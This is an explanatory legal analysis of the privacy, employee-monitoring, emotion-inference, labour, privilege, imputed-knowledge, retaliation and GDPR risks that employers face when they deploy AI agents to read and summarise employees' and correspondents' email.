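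The main case on meeting assistants began as *Brewer v. Otter.ai* in August 2025 and is now called *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Otter's software joins online meetings and transcribes them. The company's privacy policy leaves it to customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Otter argued that it only provides a service to the host of the meeting.

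In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping claims against Otter.ai proceed. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), she found it plausible that Otter had kept the conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing AI models. She also accepted that recording private conversations without consent was an injury. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

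This ruling, too, only denied a motion to dismiss. It offers limited support for the capability test, because a vendor that actually trains its models on conversations would probably be an outsider under the tool test as well.

A newer suit, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, concerns a notetaker that records sound directly from the user's computer, so other participants see no bot in the meeting. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that Granola offers ways to notify participants, but customers have to switch them on. The plaintiff also makes a federal claim, which the customer's consent would normally defeat, so she argues that Granola intercepted the meetings in order to break California law. That argument is weak if the recording is the only violation, because the federal exception to consent requires a separate crime or tort.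 It is stronger if the later use of the recordings was itself unlawful.

### The client's thread under both tests

Suppose the client writes from California and the agent reads her messages before delivery, so the vendor has no defence based on timing. Whether the vendor counts as an eavesdropper then depends mainly on what it does, or could do, with her messages.

| Vendor's position | Tool test | Capability test |
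|---|---|---|
| It trains its own models on customers' mail | Outsider | Outsider |
| It does not train on the mail, but its terms allow this if the employer agrees | Tool | Probably an outsider, as in *Ambriz* |
| The contract forbids other uses and the system prevents them | Tool | Probably a tool |

If different companies supply the agent and the model, the employer has to ask these questions about each company. District judges disagree about which test to use, but a growing number have chosen the capability test, so an employer should plan for that one.

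If the agent unlawfully read mail from 200 correspondents in California and each proved one violation, the statutory damages would be $1 million (200 × $5,000). The $5,000 applies per violation, and a court might treat each message as a separate violation, in which case five messages per person would raise the total to $5 million. The client could sue the vendor directly and the employer under the fourth clause.

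Section 637.2 does not expressly let a judge award less than $5,000 for a proven violation. Several things could still reduce the total:

- Some messages may have been read only after delivery.
- Some correspondents may have known about the agent and consented. In 2014 Koh refused to let the Gmail plaintiffs sue as a class, because the court would have had to examine consent person by person. Few people would bring a $5,000 claim alone.
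- A federal court may find that some correspondents lack standing. This is less reliable protection than it looks, because state courts can be less strict. Bleicher and Landis suggest that the plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a suit over a restaurant's telephone agent, made only state-law claims in order to stay in state court.
- Very large awards can violate the constitutional right to due process. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ordered a trial court to reconsider a $925 million award for automated calls on this ground. An award of $1 million to 200 people is unlikely to qualify.

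### What notices and limits on training can cure

A notice works only if the correspondent receives it before the agent reads her message. In 2022, in an earlier appeal in *Javier*, the Ninth Circuit held that section 631 requires prior consent. A line in the account manager's email signature therefore comes too late for the client's first message, although it may cover her later ones. The company could put the notice in its client contracts and beside the email address on its website, but strangers who found the address elsewhere would not see it. Koh rejected Google's argument that people consent to scanning simply by writing to a Gmail user.

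The wording of the notice also matters. In *Thompson*, the caller heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this did not disclose that an outside AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. No court has yet accepted that argument in her case, but an employer can avoid it by naming the vendor in the notice and describing what the vendor does with the mail.

Limits on vendor training help with people who receive no notice, because they make the vendor look more like a tool. Weil recommends that both the contract and the design of the service prevent the vendor from using the content independently. After *Ambriz*, a promise not to train without the employer's permission may be too weak, since it implies that the vendor could train if the employer agreed. These limits do not supply consent under section 632, which applies even to a party that records its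 own meeting. They also do not cover a tool that an employee connects to her mailbox herself, because she accepts the vendor's standard terms without any negotiation by the employer.

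## When reading mail counts as monitoring employees

An employer with lawful access to a mailbox may still have to tell its staff that it is monitoring them. Several US states require such notice, and from January 2027 California will also prohibit employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer how employees feel. Most companies buy an inbox agent to save time on email rather than to watch staff. Whether these laws still apply to them depends on how each law defines monitoring.

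### The notice statutes

Connecticut has the broadest definition. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026), which replaced the text of section 31-48d on October 1, covers any collection of information about employees' activities or communications on the employer's premises, except by direct observation. It applies whatever the employer's reason for collecting the information. An agent that summarises staff mail collects such information, so it seems to count as monitoring. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) advises employers to check AI note-takers and chatbots for the same reason.

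The employer's best counterargument rests on the phrase "on an employer's premises". If an employee writes from home and the vendor's servers are in another state, it is hard to say anything happened on the premises. The answer is less clear if she writes at her desk in a Hartford office while the agent runs in the cloud.

New York and Delaware use narrower wording. Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C* and section 705 in the Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* chapter both apply to an employer that monitors or "otherwise intercepts" employees' email. Neither law defines "monitor", so an employer could argue that the word means watching people, which a drafting assistant doesn't do.

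The exception for system maintenance weakens the argument that monitoring means only watching people. In both states, it covers a process that manages the type or volume of email, does not target a particular person, and runs solely to maintain or protect the computer system. Spam filters are the obvious example, and legislators would hardly have needed to exempt them if that argument were right. The exception doesn't cover an inbox agent that drafts replies, because drafting replies is not maintenance. Even if the agent also blocks junk mail, it doesn't run solely to maintain or protect the system.

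A better argument for employers relies on the word "otherwise", which implies that monitoring is a kind of interception. Courts usually confine interception under the federal Wiretap Act to messages in transit, and a state court might read these statutes the same way. The statutes would then not cover an agent that reads only delivered mail. But giving notice costs so little that few employers would gain much from testing this argument in court.

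| | New York | Connecticut | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | Monitoring or intercepting employees' email, calls or internet use | Collecting information on the premises about employees' activities or communications | Monitoring or intercepting employees' email, calls or internet use |
| Form of notice | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges, and a posted notice | A posted notice of the types and locations of monitoring, plus a written statement for new hires | A notice on each day the employee uses company email or internet, or a single notice that she acknowledges |
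| Exception for system maintenance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence | The same as New York | $100 per violation |
| Government employers | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

None of the three requires the employer to mention AI. In New York, the notice must warn employees that the employer may monitor all their email, at any time and "by any lawful means". In the running example, New York staff who signed that wording when they joined have probably had all the notice the statute requires, even if the company bought the agent years later. The Connecticut Department of Labor published a sample form under the older version of the state's law that simply lists "Computer" alongside telephone, camera and radio.

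A notice this general is weaker evidence of consent. It shows that an employee knew her employer might read her mail, but not that she agreed to let a vendor keep it or train a model on it. It also can't legalise an unlawful interception, because New York's wording covers only lawful means and Connecticut's definition excludes any collection that state or federal law prohibits.

Connecticut's new requirement to name specific locations suits cameras better than email. An employer could comply by listing every office where staff use company mail. It does not have to give locations if it has reasonable grounds to monitor for security and employee safety. It can also monitor without prior notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct, a violation of someone's legal rights or a hostile workplace, provided that monitoring may produce evidence. In a Connecticut office, the harassment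 complaint in the running example might justify an unannounced search of the accused person's mailbox, but it would not excuse the employer for failing to give notice of an agent that was already reading everyone's mail.

Maine joined these states in 2026. According to the Maine Department of Labor, employers must give notice before surveillance begins, tell applicants about it during the interview process and notify current staff in writing every year. Each violation carries a penalty of $100 to $500 (Storey, *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*).

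Two laws outside the United States require more detail. In Ontario, an employer with at least 25 employees must have a written policy that states whether it monitors them electronically, how and in what circumstances, and what it may use the information for. The employer only has to disclose these things, because the province's employment statute expressly leaves it free to use what it collects. New South Wales requires written notice, normally at least 14 days before surveillance begins, that explains how the surveillance will work and whether it will be continuous. The state's definition of computer surveillance includes software that monitors or records the sending and receipt of email, which fits many inbox agents. An employer there needs a magistrate's permission to monitor staff secretly.

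### California's ban on inferring emotion

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system that collects, or helps to collect, employee data, communications or behaviour "by means other than direct observation by a person". An inbox agent meets this definition even if nobody bought it for surveillance.

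Business groups objected to this breadth while the bill was in the legislature, warning that even "simple email storage systems" might count, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026). A companion law that Newsom signed the same day supports their reading. It restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms and uses nearly the same definition, but expressly excludes smoke detectors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026). Legislators would not have needed that exclusion if the definition covered only tools that employers install to watch people.

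The broad definition has limited consequences, because AB 1883 doesn't require notice and bans only two uses of AI on employees. One is collecting "neural data", which comes from measuring the nervous system and so isn't relevant to email. The other, which is relevant, is recognising, inferring or predicting "an individual's emotional state".

The text of this ban does not limit it to biometric data, such as measurements of the face or voice, though some press coverage describes it that way. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a ban on predicting emotions from workers' biometric data. An early draft did have that limit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026). The draft defined emotion recognition as the analysis of biometric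 data and physical state, including facial expressions, vocal intonation and heart rate. Legislators removed the definition in April.

A court would probably apply the ban to text. An employer could still argue that legislators had only biometric tools in mind, because the examples of emotion recognition that supporters gave the privacy committee mostly involved faces, voices and heart rates. But the committee's own analysis described the April amendments as a move toward "largely technology neutral language". It also quoted an article about workplace software that issues alerts about "toxic communication tone or language", so legislators knew that some tools analyse words. The final wording also supports a broad reading, because it excludes information "inferred from nonneural information" from neural data but places no similar limit on the sources of an inference about emotion.

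#### Three things the agent might write

The "disengaged" label in the running example is the most likely to violate the law. The agent based it on the tone of the worker's email, so the label looks like an inference about her mood. AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state", so the company could argue that "disengaged" describes her commitment to her job rather than a feeling. That defence would be reasonable if the agent had counted late replies instead of judging tone. If the company used the label to discipline her, another new California law, SB 947, could also apply.

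HR Dive describes Burger King's assistant "Patty", which runs in employees' headsets and detects phrases associated with friendliness. Recording that an employee said "thank you" doesn't require inferring her emotions, as scoring how friendly she feels would. Similarly, it is safer for an employer to have its inbox agent report what people wrote and asked for than to have it infer how they feel.

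A summary that calls a colleague's message angry is harder to classify. If he wrote "I am furious about the new schedule", repeating this in a summary involves very little inference, but the ban on "recognizing" an emotion might still cover it. If he wrote only "Please explain this decision" and the agent added the word "angry", it inferred the emotion. The employer could reply that the law prohibits using a tool *for* recognizing emotions, and that it uses this one for summaries. That reply is more convincing if the agent occasionally describes a message as angry than if it moves angry messages to the top of a manager's inbox.

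The same summary of a client's message is probably lawful, because the ban applies only to AI that the employer uses "on employees". The ban's reference to "an individual's" emotional state could otherwise include a client's.

A tone suggestion that only the writer sees carries the least risk. A warning that a draft "may sound angry" predicts how a reader will take it. The writer may be calm, and she can ignore the warning without anyone else knowing. However, AB 1883 has no exception for private output, so the employer's position depends on the suggestion staying private. It may not, because a company can search Copilot's stored responses. A monthly report to managers on who received the most warnings would be little different from the "disengaged" label.

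#### Safety, penalties and enforcement

The law does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the banned uses. HR Dive reads this clause as permitting any tool used for safety, but Barnes & Thornburg reads it as barring even safety tools from inferring emotions. The April version of the bill clearly took the stricter reading. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that a later draft exempted tools used to ensure safety, and that legislators then rewrote the exemption, which slightly favours the stricter reading. An employer worried about violence can avoid the problem by having the agent flag explicit threats instead of angry moods.

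The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg points out that officials might count violations per employee, per use or per incident. Suppose 150 of the 400 people in the running example work in California. One label for each of them could cost $75,000. If the agent updated the labels every week for a year and each update counted separately, the maximum would be $3.9 million (150 × 52 × $500).

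California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and they can seek punitive damages and legal fees as well as the penalty. Amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, but the final text still lists an employee among those who "may recover a penalty". An employee could rely on that phrase, but a court would probably give more weight to the legislature's deletion of the right to sue. She might instead try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue on the state's behalf over many Labor Code violations.

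### The European Union's narrower ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition is limited to systems that use biometric data, although Article 5 doesn't mention this. The limit comes from another article, which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data covers personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

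The European Commission read the two provisions together in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from how a person types, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, but not software that analyses written text to determine the style or tone of an article, because the text is not biometric data.

In the Madrid office, the "disengaged" label, the angry summary and the tone suggestion all appear to fall outside the EU's ban as long as the agent relies only on words. The Commission's example concerns a written article, a less serious case than labelling a worker, but the same reasoning applies to both. The result would change if the agent analysed how fast the worker typed or how her voice sounded in a recorded message. An employee could also argue that Article 5 should apply as written, without the biometric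 limit. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

California's ban probably covers the label, but the penalty is at most $500 per violation. The EU's ban probably does not cover it, but a company that breaks that ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Commission's strict interpretation of the safety exception, an employer may not use it to justify general monitoring of stress or software that looks for burnout. Even if the EU ban does not cover the label, the Madrid office must comply with European data protection law.

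### Intrusion and the limits of a company policy

An employee who wants compensation for the reading itself may have to rely on the tort of *intrusion upon seclusion*. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, this means intentionally intruding on another person's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The employee does not have to show that anyone published what they learned. Notice statutes don't necessarily replace such claims, and Delaware's expressly preserves them.

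New York's courts do not recognise the tort, so the company's New York staff would need another basis for a claim. California recognises it, and its constitution also gives people a right to privacy that they can enforce against private employers.

A claimant must first show that she reasonably expected privacy, and employers write policies to remove that expectation. Brightmine's template *Electronic Monitoring Handbook Statement* includes the typical warning that staff "should not expect that these communications are private". California courts have given such warnings considerable weight. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), the court held that an employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy even in a company computer he used at home, because he had signed a policy that allowed the company to monitor it. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), an employee emailed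 her lawyer from her work account despite a similar policy. She argued that the company did not check people's mail, but the court still refused to treat the messages as confidential, comparing them to a loud conversation with a lawyer in the employer's conference room with the door open.

Some courts have sided with the employer even when it had not warned employees that it might read their email. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a company promised its staff that their email would stay confidential, then fired a man over messages to his supervisor. A federal court in Pennsylvania found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he sent over the company's system. This was an early decision, and an employer would be unwise to assume that every court today would let it break such a promise.

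A policy protects an employer less when the agent reads mail outside the company's system. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), an employee used a company laptop to write to her lawyer through her personal Yahoo account. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that she could reasonably expect privacy, partly because the policy did not mention personal accounts. The court added that even a clear policy would not entitle the employer to read her emails with her lawyer. An agent that works through the browser could easily access the same kind of messages.

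The policy's stated purpose may matter too. In Brightmine's template, that purpose is to protect employees and company assets. An employee who accepts this could still object that grading her mood protects neither. Her argument would be weaker if the policy described the agent and what it did with her messages.

A claimant who had a reasonable expectation of privacy must still show that the intrusion was highly offensive, which is difficult. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a children's home in California hid a camera in an office shared by two employees to catch whoever was viewing pornography there at night. The camera never recorded either employee, but the California Supreme Court held that its ability to record them was enough to count as an intrusion. The court also held that the employees could reasonably expect that nobody would secretly install such a camera. They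 still lost because the director had a serious reason for the camera and used it only for a limited time, after they had gone home.

*Hernandez* makes it risky for an employer to argue in its defense that no human read the mail. It also suggests that ordinary summaries of business email, made for a legitimate purpose and under a clear policy, would rarely be offensive enough to create liability. An agent that secretly graded every worker's mood would be harder to defend, because it would run all day and cover people nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

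The client and other correspondents never accepted the company's policy, so the policy alone cannot remove their expectation of privacy. But choosing to send the message to a company mailbox weakens their claim, because they could expect the recipient to share it with colleagues. The woman who reported harassment has a similar problem because she sent her complaint to her employer so that the company would act on it, even if she may have expected only her manager and a few others to see it. Her intrusion claim would be stronger if the agent had read a message about the harassment in her personal account.

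## Protected messages and what the employer is taken to know

An employer may have the right to read a mailbox but still face limits on what it does with particular messages. US law protects employees who organise or complain together about pay, and it protects an employee's correspondence with her own lawyer. An inbox agent opens these messages along with everything else, often before any manager sees them, which raises the question of whether the employer then "knows" what they contain.

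### Organising and complaints about pay

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in "other concerted activities". These include discussing wages (Teachout, 2026, *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement*). Employees have these rights even if they don't have a union, and Section 8(a)(1) prohibits employers from interfering with them. In the running example, the worker's note to a colleague about organising over pay is *protected concerted activity*.

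The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, developed its surveillance rules long before email. An employer may observe organising that happens in the open, but it breaks the law if it goes out of its way to watch or gives employees the impression that it is watching. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the Board said an employer may monitor its email system for legitimate reasons as long as it does nothing unusual, such as watching more closely during an organising campaign. The Board later overruled that decision's main holding, which let employees use company email to organise, but the surveillance rule comes from older cases.

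An agent that reads all mail every day for the same business purpose probably complies with the Act, but one instructed to flag the word "union" does not. A harder case is an agent that reports in a manager's weekly summary, without being asked, that two employees plan to approach the company together about pay. The manager then knows about the organising, which is one of the things the Board's lawyers must prove if the company later fires either employee for it. If the manager mentions the report to one of them, that employee may reasonably conclude that the company watches for such messages. Creating that impression can violate the Act even if nobody meant to spy. Neither the Board nor a court has decided a case about an inbox agent.

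In a 2022 memo, the Board's General Counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, proposed a stricter rule under which the Board would presume a violation when an employer's electronic monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. The Board never adopted the proposal, and the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* page shows that an acting General Counsel rescinded the memo in February 2025. The current General Counsel, Crystal Carey, has endorsed some of the acting General Counsel's rescissions, according to Law and the Workplace's *No Harm, No Foul* (2026). In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey does not mention electronic monitoring, but she says she will urge the Board to revisit two decisions on the scope of protected activity.

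The older decisions bind until the Board overrules them. By tradition, that takes three votes, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) explains. The Board now has a 3–1 Republican majority, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, so its Republican members have enough votes to do so.

An employee cannot sue under section 8(a)(1) herself. She files a charge, and the General Counsel's office decides whether to pursue it, so Carey's priorities matter. Teachout reports that Carey has told regional offices to bring fewer cases against workplace rules that only might discourage employees. A worker therefore has poor prospects at present if her only claim is that the agent makes her afraid to discuss pay. She has a conventional case if the company punished her over her note, and in California SB 947 adds a separate rule on protected rights.

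### Mail to an employee's own lawyer

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with her lawyer out of evidence. The best-known workplace case is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Stengart v. Loving Care*, in which an employee emailed her lawyer from a company laptop. Without her knowledge, the browser saved a copy of every page she viewed. After she sued, the company's forensic expert recovered seven or eight of the emails. The company's lawyers read them, used what they learned, and told her side only months later.

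The court held that the privilege survived. It also found that the company's lawyers had broken a professional rule requiring them to stop reading, notify the sender and return the messages. It left the penalty to the trial court, which could consider removing the firm from the case.

Stengart kept her privilege even though her emails were copied automatically, which should help an employee whose personal webmail an agent has summarised through the browser. Privilege is less secure for mail sent from a company account. Many courts ask four questions from *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005): whether the company bans personal use, whether it monitors email, whether outsiders have a right of access, and whether the employee knew of the policies. A company-wide agent can change the answers, because software now reads every message, the vendor may have access, and employees who are given proper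 notice will know about both. Installing the agent could therefore weaken the privilege of anyone who writes to a lawyer from a company account.

With an agent, a human resources manager may also be the first person at the company to see a lawyer's advice to an employee. The professional rule that requires lawyers to stop reading such messages does not bind the manager. If the manager passes the agent's summary to the company's lawyers, they face much the same problem as the firm in *Stengart*. No court has ruled on an inbox agent's summary of an employee's privileged mail. An employer can avoid this dispute by keeping the agent out of personal webmail and messages to and from law firms that represent employees.

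### Whether the employer knows what its agent has read

Suppose the manager never opened the harassment complaint, but the agent did. The employee could argue:

1. The law treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows.
2. The inbox agent works for the employer.
3. The inbox agent read the complaint, so the employer knew about it.

No court has decided whether this argument works for an inbox agent.

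Under the well-established rule in section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is charged with facts that its legal agent knows, or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this *imputed knowledge*. A federal appeals court treated the general rule as "axiomatic", according to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement of Agency*.

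*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector who hires an agent to buy land for a museum. The agent learns that a third person has an unrecorded claim on the land but does not tell the collector. The collector still takes the land subject to that claim, because the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the collector. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues that agents have a reason to withhold facts their principals would rather not hear. Without imputation, a principal could benefit from that silence.

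That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for software, because an employer could configure an agent to summarise sales leads and skip complaints, then claim not to know about the complaints. But "agent" has two senses here. The inbox agent works for the employer as equipment does. The definition of agency in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) covers only persons, and a comment elsewhere in the Restatement says a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. Section 5.03 treats one person's knowledge as another's, and here no person has read the complaint.

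The employee could instead name the vendor as the legal agent, since a company is a legal person. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends the use of that approach in a discrimination suit against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. The judge saw nothing in the federal discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating work to an automated agent from delegating it to a human one. But that suit concerns who is responsible for a decision. Nobody at the vendor read the harassment complaint either, so naming the vendor does not provide any knowledge that could be attributed to the employer.

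Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, offer a way around the missing person. They argue that legal intent has never depended on looking inside a mind. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, sometimes by adding together what several employees knew separately. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose after considering five factors:

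- how independently the system acts;
- how persistently it pursues a goal;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

Responsibility would stay with the people and companies that build and use the system. They reject legal personhood for AI.

To test persistence, they had an AI agent try to build a server program despite faults such as missing components and blocked file permissions. Over fifty trials it often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This is decent evidence of persistence in a coding task, but it has little bearing on whether software that has processed a complaint "knows" about it. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject, as founder and chief executive of a company that says it is building legal infrastructure for AI agents (Nay, 2026, *The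 Legal Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

A court could still extend this approach from intent to knowledge by asking what the software did with the message. Software that marked the complaint urgent and drafted a reply used the information much as a human assistant would. The case for imputing knowledge to the employer is weak if the software only indexed the complaint among thousands of other messages.

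Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, by contrast, argue in a 2024 post on Oxford Law Blogs that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so the law should set standards for the people who design and use them. The law already works this way for many workplace claims. The employee only has to show that the employer *should have known*, which does not require imputation.

### Where "should have known" is enough

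#### Harassment

When a co-worker is the harasser, an employer is liable if it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to act. When a supervisor is the harasser, the employer is liable by default under the Supreme Court's 1998 decisions in *Faragher* and *Ellerth*. If the supervisor took no formal action against the employee, such as dismissal, the employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

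In the running example, the woman wrote to her line manager. If the manager read the message, the company probably knew, regardless of what the AI agent did. The agent's role matters if the manager never opened the message or is the harasser, and it can matter if the person who read it is too junior for their knowledge to count as the company's. In *Huston v. Procter & Gamble* (2009), the Third Circuit refused to impute to the company the knowledge of two low-level supervisors whose jobs did not include dealing with harassment.

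Courts have not taken an employer to know what a message says merely because it holds the message on a server. In *Blakey v. Continental Airlines* (2000), a case about insults on a pilots' electronic message board, the New Jersey Supreme Court said that employers have no duty to monitor employees' private communications but must act once they have reason to know of harassment connected with the workplace. In *Doe v. XYC Corp.* (2005), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company able to check an employee's computer had a duty to investigate after its staff noticed him visiting pornographic sites at work.

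If an agent puts an employee's complaint in a daily digest for human resources, the company has received a warning, even if nobody reads the digest. If the agent only stored the complaint, the employee would have to argue that a reasonable employer with this software would have set it to look for complaints. That argument is plausible, but accepting it would push employers toward the close monitoring that other laws discourage.

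#### Unpaid after-hours work

The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay hourly staff, and others entitled to overtime, for work they "suffer or permit". That includes work nobody asked for, if the employer knew or had reason to believe it was happening. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2017), police officers sought overtime for answering messages on their BlackBerrys off duty. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the city and said the test was what the city should have known through reasonable diligence, not what it could have found by searching its records.

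The U.S. Department of Labor took a similar view in 2020, saying that an employer with a reasonable system for reporting hours generally need not make "impractical" efforts, such as sorting through records of when staff used their devices.

An inbox agent can do that sorting with little effort, which weakens the excuse. If it reports to a manager that a worker answered clients after 10 p.m. on four nights last week, and her timesheet shows none of those hours, the company has reason to believe she is working unpaid. If the agent has the timestamps but has never reported them, *Allen* still favours the employer.

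#### The duty to preserve evidence

A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably should anticipate a lawsuit. A message such as "my lawyer will be in touch" can trigger this duty, and a company that receives it through an agent's summary will struggle to argue that it had no warning.

The agent can also destroy evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information and nobody can restore or replace it. An employer would struggle to show it took reasonable steps if it left an agent free to delete mail after a harassment complaint arrived. Copilot's saved "memories" are also at risk because legal holds do not cover them.

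The most severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable, require a finding that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A deletion that nobody ordered would not normally meet that standard, but it could if managers knew the agent was deleting relevant mail and let it continue.

### Discipline based on a complaint no manager has read

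Now suppose that not knowing about a complaint helps the employer. The agent labels the woman who reported harassment "disengaged", partly because the distressed tone of her complaint lowered its assessment of her email. A manager who has never heard of the complaint then disciplines her because of the label.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from punishing someone for complaining of harassment. Courts generally require proof that the decision-maker knew of the complaint, and this manager did not know of it. The employee's best-known way around that requirement is the *cat's paw* doctrine, named after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire.

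The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Staub, a hospital technician and Army reservist, had two supervisors who resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, which he said was unfounded, and the other later reported that he had violated it. The head of human resources, who did not share their hostility, relied on the report and fired him. A jury awarded him $57,640.

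The Court held that an employer is liable in these circumstances if three things are true:

- a supervisor acted from an unlawful motive;
- the supervisor intended the act to cause the dismissal or other penalty;
- the act was a proximate cause of it, meaning the link was not too remote.

In *Staub*, the Supreme Court declined to combine one employee's motive with another's innocent decision unless the first employee intended the outcome. The statute in that case protects members of the armed forces, but the Court called it "very similar" to Title VII, and lower courts have applied the doctrine to retaliation claims.

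Part of the reasoning in *Staub* fits software well. The agent's label was a direct cause of the discipline. The Court also reasoned that an employer who relies on a biased supervisor's facts has in effect delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor, and a manager who acts on the agent's label has delegated at least as much. But the agent had no grudge against the worker and did not aim to have her disciplined, and the Court said that a foreseeable result is not enough without that intent.

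Gervais and Nay's factors don't easily close this gap. An agent told to find disengaged staff may pursue that goal persistently, but the employee needs to show that the agent's goal was to punish people who complain. As the law stands, software alone probably cannot count as the biased subordinate, though no court has ruled on the question.

The employee would have a stronger argument if she could show that a person had the required intent. Under *Staub*, intent includes believing that a result is substantially certain. If the company's staff learned that complaints reliably lowered people's ratings and kept using the ratings for discipline, she could argue that they intended the effect.

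She could also try a negligence theory. *Staub* left open whether a co-worker, rather than a supervisor, can be the source of the bias. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), the Second Circuit held that a co-worker can be, if the employer negligently gave effect to the co-worker's retaliation. *Extending the Cat's Paw Too Far*, an article in a University of Chicago law journal, objects that this forces employers to mediate disputes between staff. *Vasquez* still required a human with a retaliatory motive, so a court would have to extend it to cover a label that nobody intended as retaliation.

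Causation may be easier to prove with an AI agent than with a human supervisor. An expert could run the same agent on the employee's mailbox many times, with and without the complaint, and compare the labels it assigns. If "disengaged" appeared only when the complaint was included, that would be strong evidence that the complaint caused the label, though not that anyone had a motive.

An employer can reduce the risk by having someone investigate before acting on a label. The Court in *Staub* refused to make an investigation an automatic defence, because the investigator may simply repeat the biased facts. But a separate inquiry can work. *No 'Cat's Paw' Liability if Decision-Makers Conducted Their Own Investigations* (Deschenaux, 2022) reports that an appeals court ruled for an employer that had other managers investigate independently before it fired a woman who had taken family leave. With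 an inbox agent, a proper investigation means reading the messages behind the label. The investigator will then find the harassment complaint, and the company can no longer say that nobody knew about it.

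## Reading employees' mail under European data protection law

In Madrid, the company needs a legal reason before its agent may read anything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person, including reading, summarising and storing it. Many American cases depend on whether software copied a message in transit or opened it after delivery, but the GDPR applies either way. It also protects people outside Europe when the processing is part of a European office's activities, so a client in California who writes to the Madrid office has European rights over her message. The United Kingdom's version, the UK GDPR, has mostly the same rules.

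### Controllers, processors and tools that staff bring in

Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. The company in the running example is a controller because it chose the agent and connected it to the mailboxes. The vendor is normally a processor, under a contract that limits it to the company's instructions. If the vendor also trains models on the mail for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that training and needs its own legal basis. The vendor's role depends on what it decides to do with the mail, whereas California's capability test depends on what it could do.

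For harder cases, the Spanish data protection authority's guidelines, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, February 2026), recommend asking what the roles would be if people did the same work. Their example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar and books the travel. If an office assistant did this, the employer alone would be responsible. If an outside travel agency did it, the agency would be a processor, and so is a company that supplies the agent as a service. The comparison is less helpful for a company-wide inbox agent, because no employer would have one assistant read 400 people's mail all day.

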